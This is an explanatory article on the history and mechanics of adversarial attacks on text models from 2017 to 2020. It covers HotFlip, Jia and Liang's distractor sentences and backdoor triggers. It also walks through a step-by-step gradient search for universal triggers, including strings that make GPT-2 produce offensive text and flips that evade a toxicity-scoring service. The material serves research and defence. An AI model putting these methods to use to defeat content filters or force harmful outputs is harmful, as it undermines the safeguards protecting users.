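# Universal adversarial triggers in language processing before chat models (2017–2020)

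## Text models and adversarial examples up to 2017

A universal adversarial trigger is a short string of tokens that, added to any input of a given kind, pushes a language-processing model toward an output an attacker has chosen. Tokens are the units a model reads, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) named the idea in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. One of their triggers is "zoning tapping fiennes". Although these words express no dislike of a film, putting them in front of positive film reviews reduced the accuracy of a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative from 86.2% to 29.1%.

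The researchers found the string with a search that used the gradients of the unmodified model. The search method grew out of attacks on image classifiers, which date from 2013, and attempts in 2016 and 2017 to mislead text models.

### How a text model reaches a prediction

A text model computes with numbers, so it first converts tokens into numbers. If its vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, each token has a one-hot vector x, a list of 10,000 numbers with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying x by the embedding matrix L, a table of learned numbers, picks out one column of L. This column is the token's embedding, e = Lx, a much shorter list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation.

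The later layers combine the embeddings of all the tokens and produce one score for each possible label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) describes a sentiment model of this kind. Its embeddings start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

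Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a given target. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss measures how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes when each number used to calculate it changes slightly. Developers compute the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can leave the weights unchanged and compute the gradient with respect to the input to find which small changes to the input would raise the loss on the correct label, or lower the loss on a wrong label the attacker prefers.

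The trigger experiments of 2019 used three tasks with public datasets:

- In sentiment analysis, a model labels a text as positive or negative. The data come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), for which Socher and colleagues had people rate the phrases in 11,855 sentences from film reviews.
- In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The Stanford dataset for this task, SNLI, comes from Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, and holds 570,152 pairs. If the first sentence describes two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" a contradiction.
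- In question answering, a model gets a paragraph and a question and marks the stretch of the paragraph that answers it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 such questions on Wikipedia articles.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, the language model that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. GPT-2 is a base model, trained on millions of web pages only to continue text, not to follow instructions or refuse requests.

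### Small changes to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image altered to make a classifier mislabel it, with changes too small for people to notice. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f output l, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping all pixel values in their valid range. In one set of pictures, the classifier labeled every altered image an ostrich.

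The altered images also caused errors in networks they were not made for, an effect now known as transfer. On handwritten digits, the other networks' error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

Finding each change took a slow optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

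x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss for the correct label y, θ is the model's weights and ε is a small number. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the network classified a picture of a panda as a "gibbon". To make the model predict a particular wrong label, an attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

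Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the number of inputs. In a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, moving every input by ε in the worst direction changes the total by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the weights. Each change is tiny, but a photograph has many thousands of pixel values, so the total change can be large. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

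None of this carries over directly to text, because a token cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker could move the embedding of "film" a little in the direction of the gradient, but the resulting vector would almost certainly not match any token, so nobody could type it. Replacing a single word can also reverse what a sentence means, whereas a small enough change to an image leaves its content intact.

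### One change for every image

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack does not. A targeted attack is meant to cause one particular wrong output, and an untargeted attack is meant to cause any error. The fast gradient sign method, in its usual form, is white-box and needs a new calculation for every image. A universal attack uses the same change on most or all inputs of a kind, so the attacker can prepare the change in advance and give it to others.

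Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such changes exist for image classifiers. They looked for a single pattern v to add to every image, under two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the pattern's size, by some chosen measure p, to at most ξ. The second requires the pattern to change the classifier's label k for a randomly drawn image x with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. When the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest addition that would, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result to the permitted size if necessary. It goes through the set again until the pattern changes enough labels.

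They made patterns from 10,000 training images and tested them on 50,000 others, allowing no pixel value to change by more than 10 on a scale that runs to about 250. Across six networks, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of images. A pattern made from only 500 images still changed more than 30% of labels on one network. Patterns also worked on networks they weren't made for, though less well. One made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five. These rates count any change of label, so they are not comparable with success rates for attacks that need one particular answer. Retraining a network on altered images helped only a little, as a new pattern still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%.

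The reason one pattern works on so many images is less clear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed it to the boundaries between labels, which run in similar directions around many different images, so the same change moves many images across a boundary. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that suggest another explanation, in which the pattern contains its own features. These outweigh the image in the classifier's calculation, and the image behaves like noise added to the pattern.

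Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. They designed a sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen object wherever the sticker appears in the scene. To find the patch p, they maximised an average over many images x, locations l and rotations or scalings t:

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

A(p, x, l, t) is the image with the patch pasted in, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. Because the average runs over many backgrounds, the search favours a patch that works on all of them. In one demonstration, a network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but reported a toaster with 99% confidence when the printed sticker was placed beside the banana. A patch trained on four networks also worked on a fifth that was not used in training, though it had to be fairly large to fool that network reliably.

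Brown and colleagues believed that the patch exploits the way people set up image classification. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real one. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their finding that pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. The patch is the closest image counterpart to the text trigger, because both are visible additions that the attacker optimises over many inputs toward one chosen output.

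### Early attacks on text

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended gradient-based attacks to text. They attacked a film review classifier built on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. Since a changed embedding may not match any word, they took replacements from a dictionary of 10,000 words. For a word in the review, they computed whether each number in its embedding should go up or down to make the current label less likely. They then replaced the word with the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original most nearly in those directions, and continued with other words until the label changed. HotFlip, a method from the end of 2017, used the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would change the loss.

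The attack changed the network's label for all 2,000 reviews, altering an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words. The network had been trained on these reviews and had classified all of them correctly before the attack. On new reviews, its accuracy was only 78.21% even without an attack.

The word swaps were also crude. In one case the method replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent". This misled the network, but "excellent" is usually good evidence of a positive review, and the sentence no longer makes sense. Papernot and colleagues left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

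Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem of altered meaning by adding to the original text without changing it. One question in their SQuAD experiments asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly answered John Elway. When they added a sentence to the end of the paragraph saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

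Their main method, AddSent, builds such sentences from the question. It replaces names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, makes up a wrong answer of the right type, and combines the altered question and wrong answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar and discard sentences that would change the correct answer. AddSent tries the remaining sentences on the model and keeps the most harmful one, while a variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random without running the model.

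AddAny does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions repeatedly. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and the words of the question, and keeps whichever word most lowers the model's expected score. AddCommon runs the same search but tries only common words. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

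| Addition to the paragraph | What the attacker needs from the model | Average F1, four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.6 |
| AddOneSent | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Its answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Its answer probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Its answer probabilities | 6.7 |

AddSent lowered the average score of the sixteen models tested from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores fell much less, from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent. Jia and Liang concluded that, unlike image classifiers, which react to differences that do not matter, the reading models failed to register differences that did, and treated a sentence as an answer because it shared words with the question.

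That explanation fits AddSent better than AddAny, whose word strings have no meaning that a model could fail to process. The effect of AddAny's strings also depended heavily on the model. Strings made for one version of the model BiDAF cut its score to 4.8, but left two versions of a different model, Match-LSTM, at 58.4 and 60.5. AddSent's sentences transferred far better between models. Training on similar sentences gave little real protection. A retrained model scored 70.4 against AddSent, but 39.2 after Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the set of wrong answers.

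AddAny already closely resembles a trigger attack, since it adds a nonsensical string found by search. But it searches for a new string for each question, and because it doesn't use gradients, each search can take thousands of queries to the model.

### Backdoor triggers

The word "trigger" has another meaning in machine learning security. In a backdoor attack, an attacker interferes with a model's training, for instance by slipping in examples that contain a rare word and carry a label the attacker chose. The trained model works normally until an input contains that word, which researchers also call a trigger. The attacker can choose almost any word, because the training gives the word its effect.

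Unlike a backdoor, a universal adversarial trigger doesn't require access to the model's training. The developers train the model in the ordinary way, and the attacker searches for a string that already has the desired effect. Papernot and colleagues noted that their altered reviews also required no change to the training process or data. A developer may therefore find a backdoor by checking the training data for planted examples, but this check would not have exposed the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes".

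## 2017 to 2018: HotFlip and gradient-guided changes to text

Papernot and colleagues had used only the signs of the gradient to choose replacement words. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) also used the gradient's size, which made it possible to rank every possible replacement by its estimated effect on the loss. Wallace and colleagues later used this estimate to search for universal triggers, but HotFlip alters one text at a time.

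### Estimating the effect of a flip

A flip replaces one token with another. In most of the HotFlip experiments, the tokens are characters, because the attacked models read text character by character. Each position in the text has its own one-hot vector. Replacing character a with character b changes a's entry in that vector from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues represented this change as a vector v added to the input x, with −1 in a's entry, +1 in b's entry and 0 everywhere else, including at all other positions in the text.

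The next step is to compute the gradient of the loss J with respect to the one-hot vectors. This gradient exists because multiplying by the embedding matrix is an operation that has one, unlike looking up an embedding in a table, as *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on a more recent prompt search, explains. The resulting gradient has an entry for every character of the alphabet at every position, including characters that do not occur in the text. The estimated change in loss is the gradient multiplied by the flip vector:

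J(x + v, y) − J(x, y) ≈ ∇ₓJ(x, y) · v = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

Since v has only two nonzero entries, the product is the difference between two gradient entries. HotFlip calculates this difference for every position and every possible new character, and picks the change with the largest difference. All the estimates together take one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

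In one of the paper's examples, a news classifier assigned a sentence about the "mood" in Soweto to the category World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction to Science/Technology with 95% confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gradient entries are 0.3 for the current "d", 1.9 for "P" and 0.7 for "k". The estimated gains are 1.9 − 0.3 = 1.6 for "P" and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for "k", so "P" is the better choice. A flip elsewhere in the sentence to a character with an entry of 2.4 would gain only 0.4 if the character it replaced had an entry of 2.0.

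The estimate can also be written in terms of embeddings. Because an embedding is e = Lx, the entry for character b is the dot product of b's embedding and the gradient with respect to the embedding, so the estimated gain from replacing a with b is (e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑJ. A replacement therefore scores well if its embedding is far from the old one in a direction that increases the loss.

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as a series of flips. Changing "past" to "pas!t" takes two flips: the fourth character changes from "t" to "!", and the fifth changes from empty padding to "t". Changing "ships" to "hips" takes five, because every letter after the first moves one place to the left. The estimate for an insertion or deletion is the sum of the differences for its flips. Operations with many flips could score highly just because they have more terms, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divided the sum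 by √(2N), the length of a vector made of N flips. The divisor is 2 for "pas!t" and about 3.2 for "hips".

### Chaining flips with a beam search

One flip often does not change the label, so HotFlip combines several with a beam search. After scoring all single flips, it keeps the b best and applies each of them to its own copy of the text. It then computes a new gradient for each copy, scores the possible second flips, and again keeps the b best sequences. The score of a sequence of three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃ is the sum of their estimates:

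score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

Here x₀ is the original text, and x₁ and x₂ are the text after one and two changes. The search stops when the model mislabels the text or after r changes, the maximum allowed.

The estimate greatly reduces computation. A text of L characters with an alphabet of size |V| has about L|V| possible flips. A beam search that measured the true loss after each flip would need O(brL|V|) evaluations of the model, while HotFlip needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. With b = 10, r = 10, L = 300 and |V| = 70, that is about 100 passes of each kind instead of 2.1 million evaluations. The number of passes does not depend on the size of the alphabet, which matters even more for word-level models, whose vocabularies contain many thousands of words.

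Ebrahimi and colleagues timed both kinds of search on 100 texts with an average of 44 characters per sentence. They gave the gradient-based search a beam of 10 to compensate for its less exact scores, and the other search a beam of 5. Both searches eventually fooled the classifier on every text.

| Changes needed | Share of texts, true loss | Time, true loss | Share of texts, gradient | Time, gradient |
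|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 10.3 s | 34% | 0.11 s |
| 2 | 29% | 70.2 s | 29% | 0.93 s |
| 3 or more | 12% | 705 s | 37% | 2.7 s |

The gradient-based search was between 75 and 260 times faster, but needed about one more change on average because its estimates are sometimes wrong. The gradient measures the slope of the loss at the current text, and the formula extends this slope in a straight line to the new character. This works well for a tiny change to a pixel, but a flip is a full jump from one character to another, and the slope can change along the way.

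Later experiments measured the size of these errors. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) changed one character in every word of German test sentences and compared the estimated increase in loss with the true increase. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences identically. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) tested the estimate on models that match search queries to passages. The gradient ranked the best replacement token first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time.

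The estimate is therefore better for shortlisting tokens than for making the final choice. For example, in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) took the 100 tokens with the highest estimates, ran the model on each, and kept the one that worked best. AutoPrompt and GCG, two later methods for finding prompts, also rely on the HotFlip estimate.

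A search that adds one change at a time will also miss two changes that work only in combination if neither looks useful alone. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates this limit with double negatives. A beam makes such misses less likely, but the first change still has to score well enough to stay among the b best.

### Results on news articles

The main classification experiment used AG News, a dataset with 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts in four categories: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a flip only if it produced a string outside the vocabulary, so the attack could not turn one real word into another. They also limited changes to one per word and at most 10% of the characters.

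HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when only wrong answers with at least 0.9 confidence counted. The attack changed about 4% of the characters on average at a confidence threshold of 0.5, and about 5% at 0.9. Most of the effect came from the gradient rather than from the misspellings themselves. At the 0.5 threshold, making the same number of changes at random succeeded on only 2.7% of texts, and a beam search that used random numbers in place of the gradient succeeded on 6.2%.

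Changing one character could mislead the classifier partly because of how it represents words. It combines the characters of each word into a vector, and a single flip could move this vector close to those of unrelated words. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral", and "pas!t" ended up near "pasture" and "pastor".

The changes affected people much less than the classifier. At least three crowdworkers labeled each of 600 texts, half of which HotFlip had altered so that the classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered texts and 85.71% on the altered ones. The share of texts that all three workers labeled correctly was 7.95 percentage points lower for the altered texts, so the changes did cause some confusion.

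HotFlip was also fast enough to use during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20% of the characters in each training text and trained the model on the result. They chose all the flips at once from a single gradient instead of using a beam search. Training took four to five times as long as usual. They compared this with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

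| Training method | Errors on unaltered test texts | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With dropout | 7.81% | 93.59% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on altered texts made the model slightly more accurate on unaltered ones and clearly harder to attack, but HotFlip still succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts.

### Why swapping whole words nearly failed

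Readers can usually recognise a word with one wrong letter, but replacing a whole word can change what a text means. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review and the model changes its label to negative, the new label is correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore set strict rules when they attacked a word-level sentiment model trained on SST. The new word had to have a similar embedding to the old one and be the same part of speech. They also ruled out changes to very common words such as "the" and swaps between different forms of the same word.

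Under these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 successful examples with one or two changed words, 2% of the test sentences the model had classified correctly. In one, replacing "clever" with "deft" changed the model's label for a negative sentence to positive. Five crowdworkers judged each example, and for 32 of the 41, at least four agreed that the sentiment was unchanged.

The second form of the formula helps explain the low number. The estimated gain depends on the difference between the two embeddings, and the rules permit only words whose embeddings are similar. Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured similarity with embeddings adjusted on the sentiment data, because "good" and "bad" are close together in general-purpose embeddings. Using these adjusted embeddings removed many of the swaps that would have affected the model most.

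The model was much easier to fool without the rules. Replacing a single word with the unknown-word token, which an attacker can do by misspelling the word, succeeded on 22.1% of sentences. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), flipping one token was enough to change the prediction for 31.7% of sentiment examples. That paper attacked a different model, so the figures are not directly comparable, but both are far above 2%. A trigger avoids the problem in another way, by leaving the original words in place and adding new ones.

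### A network trained to imitate HotFlip

HotFlip needs the model's gradients and a new search for every text it alters. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) tried to remove both requirements by training a second network to predict which flips HotFlip would make.

They first trained a classifier on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, some of which people had labeled as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful. They then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave a low probability of toxicity. Each run produced a series of sentences, each one character different from the last. The second network learned from these steps to read a sentence and output a position and a new character. It needed no gradients from the classifier after training.

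The best version of this network needed an average of 5.05 flips per comment to change the classifier's label, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10 and 56 for random flips. The network was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 5 or 10. Gil and colleagues also tried a slower variant of HotFlip that used the gradient to discard weak candidates and then ran the classifier on the rest. This variant needed 3.2 flips, which is further evidence that errors in the gradient-based estimate made the original method somewhat less efficient.

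They also used the network against Google's Perspective API, a service that rates the toxicity of comments and whose model is not public. For 136 toxic comments, the average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67 after an average of five flips. The service's label changed for 42% of the comments, including those that moved from "toxic" only to "uncertain", the range between 0.3 and 0.7. In a separate check, people labeled 87.6% of altered toxic comments as toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

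The network learned to find weak points in comments it had never seen, which suggests that the weak points of different texts have something in common. But it still chose separate edits for each comment, and an edit made for one comment was of no use for another.

### Removing and replacing words in translations

HotFlip was an untargeted attack, though Ebrahimi and colleagues noted that a different loss would make it targeted. They also tried the untargeted method on translation models. In one example, adding an "L" to the German word "mein" ("my") changed the translation from "I wanted to fight for my country" to "I wanted to fight for Chile".

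In their 2018 paper on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues added two attacks with more specific goals. The first removes a chosen word from the translation by raising the loss on that word alone. The second replaces the word with another by lowering the loss on the new word. They tested both attacks on models that translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. In one German sentence, three changes to the word "Psychotherapeut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the English translation.

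When the goal was only to damage a translation, choosing changes by gradient worked little better than choosing them at random. The researchers measured damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human reference. The German model scored about 32 on normal text. After one change to every word, it scored between 3.9 and 5.6 with changes chosen by gradient and between 4.3 and 6.9 with random ones. These models were so sensitive to spelling errors that almost any change harmed the translation.

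The gradient made a larger difference when the attack had a specific goal. Removing a word from a German sentence's translation took an average of 1.9 character changes with the gradient and 6.5 without it. Replacing a word was harder. The researchers usually tried to insert the word the model considered second most likely at that point. When they chose the hundredth most likely word instead, the success rate fell by more than 90%.

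For these replacements, they also changed the beam search to rank candidates by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next flip, instead of by the sum of estimates alone. This worked better on translation, although a similar change had made almost no difference in the original HotFlip experiments on classifiers.

Training on altered sentences protected the translation models fairly well against the same kind of attack. The German model's score under a gradient-based attack rose from 5.50 to 26.51, with no loss on normal text. But the retrained model scored only 7.75 against a heavier form of random noise. Adding random and natural spelling errors to the training data closed most of that gap.

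### Forcing chosen outputs from text generators

An attacker who wants a particular output has a harder task with a model that writes text than with a classifier, because a classifier has only a handful of labels and a model that writes text can produce an almost unlimited number of outputs. Two groups attempted it in 2018. Cheng, Yi and colleagues attacked models that summarise or translate text, in *Seq2Sick*, and He and Glass attacked models that reply in a conversation, in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*.

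Both groups first tried to treat text like an image, adjusting the numbers in the input freely until the model produced the desired output and only then converting the result into real words. This failed on all 100 sentences that Cheng and colleagues tried. It also failed for He and Glass, who could not obtain even ordinary replies that the model was known to give. The small differences between the adjusted numbers and those of real words added up as the model read the sentence.

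Cheng and colleagues solved this by converting the input back to real words after every optimisation step. They added one penalty that kept most words unchanged and another that kept the adjusted embeddings close to those of real words. Their main attack required the output to contain certain keywords, in any position. The loss for each keyword measured how far the keyword was from being the model's first choice at the output position where it came closest.

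On summaries of news sentences about 30 words long, the attack succeeded for 99.8% of sentences with one keyword, 96.5% with two and 43.0% with three. The average number of changed words rose from about 2 to 5 and then 9.

These success rates make the models look weaker than they were. The attack inserted "detectives" and "apprehended" into a sentence about food shortages in North Korea to get "police arrest" into its summary. A summary that mentions police is partly correct for the new input. Cheng and colleagues noted that the inserted words tended to occur together with the keywords in the training data. They argued that the altered sentences kept their meaning because only 2.2% of them changed in sentiment, but a sentence can change its subject entirely without changing in sentiment. They concluded that such models are harder to attack than image classifiers.

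He and Glass wrote a list of 1,000 unacceptable replies, such as insults and threats, and searched for messages that would make a model produce them, without trying to preserve any original text. Their search goes through the message word by word. At each position it uses the gradient to select 100 candidates, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best, so errors in the gradient estimate do less harm than in HotFlip. It repeats this until a full pass brings no improvement, and starts again from ten different random messages.

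They trained models on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, and film subtitles. The table gives the share of unacceptable replies for which the search found a suitable message, under three tests. The figures are for models with attention, a mechanism that lets the model draw on every word of the message as it writes its reply.

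| Training data | Model gives the reply when it always picks the likeliest word | Words of the reply are, on average, as likely as those of real replies | Every word passes that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 57.7% | 16.7% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Film subtitles | 6.6% | 73.5% | 29.4% |

The zeros in the first column are unlikely to come from a weak search, because the same method found messages that produced 82.8% of a list of ordinary replies the Ubuntu model was known to give. The subtitles were the only training data with many hostile sentences, which probably explains why the model trained on them did worse.

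A reply can meet the threshold in the second column and still be very unlikely. For the Ubuntu model, the threshold corresponds to a probability of about 2% per word, so a four-token reply that just reached it would appear about once in seven million attempts. A given polite reply can be just as rare, but He and Glass's point was that the model did not assign lower probabilities to unacceptable replies. They traced one threat of violence to the Ubuntu chats, where people often talk about "killing" a process, meaning stopping a program. In their view, the models had been trained on what to say without also being trained on what to avoid.

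He and Glass called the messages they found "trigger inputs". Each was a complete message, up to 15 words long, that the search had built for a single target reply. The triggers of 2019 were strings meant to work when added to many different inputs, and nobody had yet searched over many inputs at once to find one.

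## 2019: Searching for one trigger that works on every input

Two groups published searches of this kind in 2019. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, by Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, was presented at ICASSP, a signal processing conference. Wallace and colleagues followed in August with a different search method and a wider range of tasks. Both groups were looking for a text counterpart to the universal patterns for images, and Moosavi-Dezfooli had worked on those patterns.

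### Why an attacker would want a universal string

HotFlip needs the model's gradients every time it alters a text, whereas a universal trigger requires them only while the attacker is searching for it. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that using the trigger requires no access to the model, and that anyone can copy it and paste it into a text, even without knowing anything about machine learning.

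Sometimes the attacker has to use a universal string. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker edits a web page so that a search engine or home assistant takes a malicious answer from it. The attacker can't know which questions users will ask, so a string made for one question would rarely help. In another scenario, someone adds a sentence to a fake news article so that a detector labels it as legitimate.

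Wallace and colleagues were also interested in triggers as a research tool. A word swap that works on one review may depend on some peculiarity of that review, but a string that works on thousands is more likely to reflect a general pattern the model has learned.

### From one input to a whole dataset

In a targeted attack on one input, the attacker has a text t and looks for trigger tokens t_adv that make the model f output the target label ỹ:

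f(t_adv; t) = ỹ

The semicolon means that the trigger and the text are joined together. The universal version replaces the single text with an average over all texts of a given kind:

arg min over t_adv of E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

T is the distribution the texts come from, L is the loss for the target label, and E is the average. The best trigger has the lowest average loss. Wallace and colleagues estimated this average on one set of examples and tested the finished trigger on others, so their results show whether it works on texts not used in the search.

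Minimising the average loss penalises a trigger that works very well on some texts and badly on others, although the average can be low without the trigger succeeding on every text. In an invented example, trigger A gives the target label a probability of 0.99 on one review and 0.10 on another, while trigger B gives it 0.60 on both. The losses for A are about 0.01 and 2.30, an average of 1.16. Both losses for B are about 0.51. The objective therefore favours B, which changes both labels, over A, which changes only one.

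In practice, some triggers were made for only one kind of input. Each sentiment trigger was made for either positive or negative reviews, and each question-answering trigger was made for one type of question, such as those beginning with "why".

Only the loss depends on the task. For classifiers, it was the cross-entropy loss for the target label. For question answering, Wallace and colleagues put the answer they wanted inside the trigger and kept it fixed, so the search chose only the words around it. The loss was the sum of two cross-entropies, one for the position where the model's answer starts and one for where it ends. For GPT-2, minimizing the loss made a set of offensive texts more likely.

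### The search step by step

The search has six steps:

1. Choose the length of the trigger.
2. Fill every position with a neutral token, for example "the the the".
3. Add the trigger to each text in a batch, compute the gradient of the target loss with respect to each trigger token's embedding, and average the gradients over the batch.
4. For each position, use the averaged gradient to score every token in the vocabulary.
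5. Run the model with the best-scoring candidates and keep those that give the lowest actual loss.
6. Repeat from step 3 with another batch until the trigger stops improving.

Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice. On the word-level sentiment model, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

Wallace and colleagues also started the search from the token closest to the average of all embeddings, and from several random strings. The final losses were similar whichever start they used, which suggests that many different triggers work about equally well.

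Step 3 makes the trigger universal. Every text contains the same trigger tokens, so the search can average the gradients for their embeddings across the batch. A direction that helps with only a few texts contributes little to the average.

Step 4 uses the HotFlip estimate with this averaged gradient. For position i, the search looks for the embedding e′ in the vocabulary that minimises

(e′ − e_adv,i)ᵀ ∇L

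where e_adv,i is the current token's embedding and ∇L is the averaged gradient. HotFlip picks the highest score because it tries to raise the loss on the correct label, while the trigger search picks the lowest because it tries to reduce the loss on the target label. The current embedding contributes the same amount to every candidate's score, so ranking the vocabulary takes only one dot product per token. For all the models in the paper, this was cheaper than running the model once.

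An example with invented numbers shows how steps 3 to 5 work together. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the current token's embedding is (0, 0). A batch of two reviews gives the gradients (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1.5), which average to (0.5, −1.0). The vocabulary contains three other tokens, and the search tests the best two.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimate from review 1 | Estimate from review 2 | Estimate from the average | Actual loss |
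|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Not tested |
| B | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.40 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.55 |

Candidate A would help the attack on review 2 but harm the attack on review 1 by more, so its average is positive and the search drops it. C has the best estimate, and a search that relied on the estimate alone would choose it. But when the search runs the model on the batch, B has the lower loss, so B goes into the trigger.

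Wallace and colleagues used five trigger words to attack a sentiment model and found that testing more candidates greatly improved the results. This fits the errors that Su and colleagues later measured in the gradient's ranking.

### How many replacements the search tests

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its trigger has six positions. This allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible triggers, and about 300,000 ways to change a single token in any one of them. In one pass over the trigger, the search ran the model on 100 candidates per position, or 600 in all. These were about 0.2% of the possible single-token changes, and the search used the gradient to rule out the rest.

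The search goes through the trigger's positions from left to right. It computes the gradient once at the start of each pass, so the candidate lists for later positions do not reflect tokens replaced earlier in that pass. However, the search tests the candidates by running the model on the trigger with those replacements in place.

Wallace and colleagues used the following settings.

| Attack | Starting trigger | Candidates per position | Beam size |
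|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, words | "the the the" | 20 | 1 |
| Sentiment, characters | "aaaa" | 20 | 3 |
| Natural language inference | "the" | 40 | 1 |
| Question answering | "the", repeated around the answer | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | "a a a a a a" | 100 | 1 |

With a beam size of 1, the search keeps only the best version of the trigger after each position. A beam size of 5 takes about five times as many tests. Wallace and colleagues had limited computing power, and they expected more candidates and larger beams to give stronger triggers.

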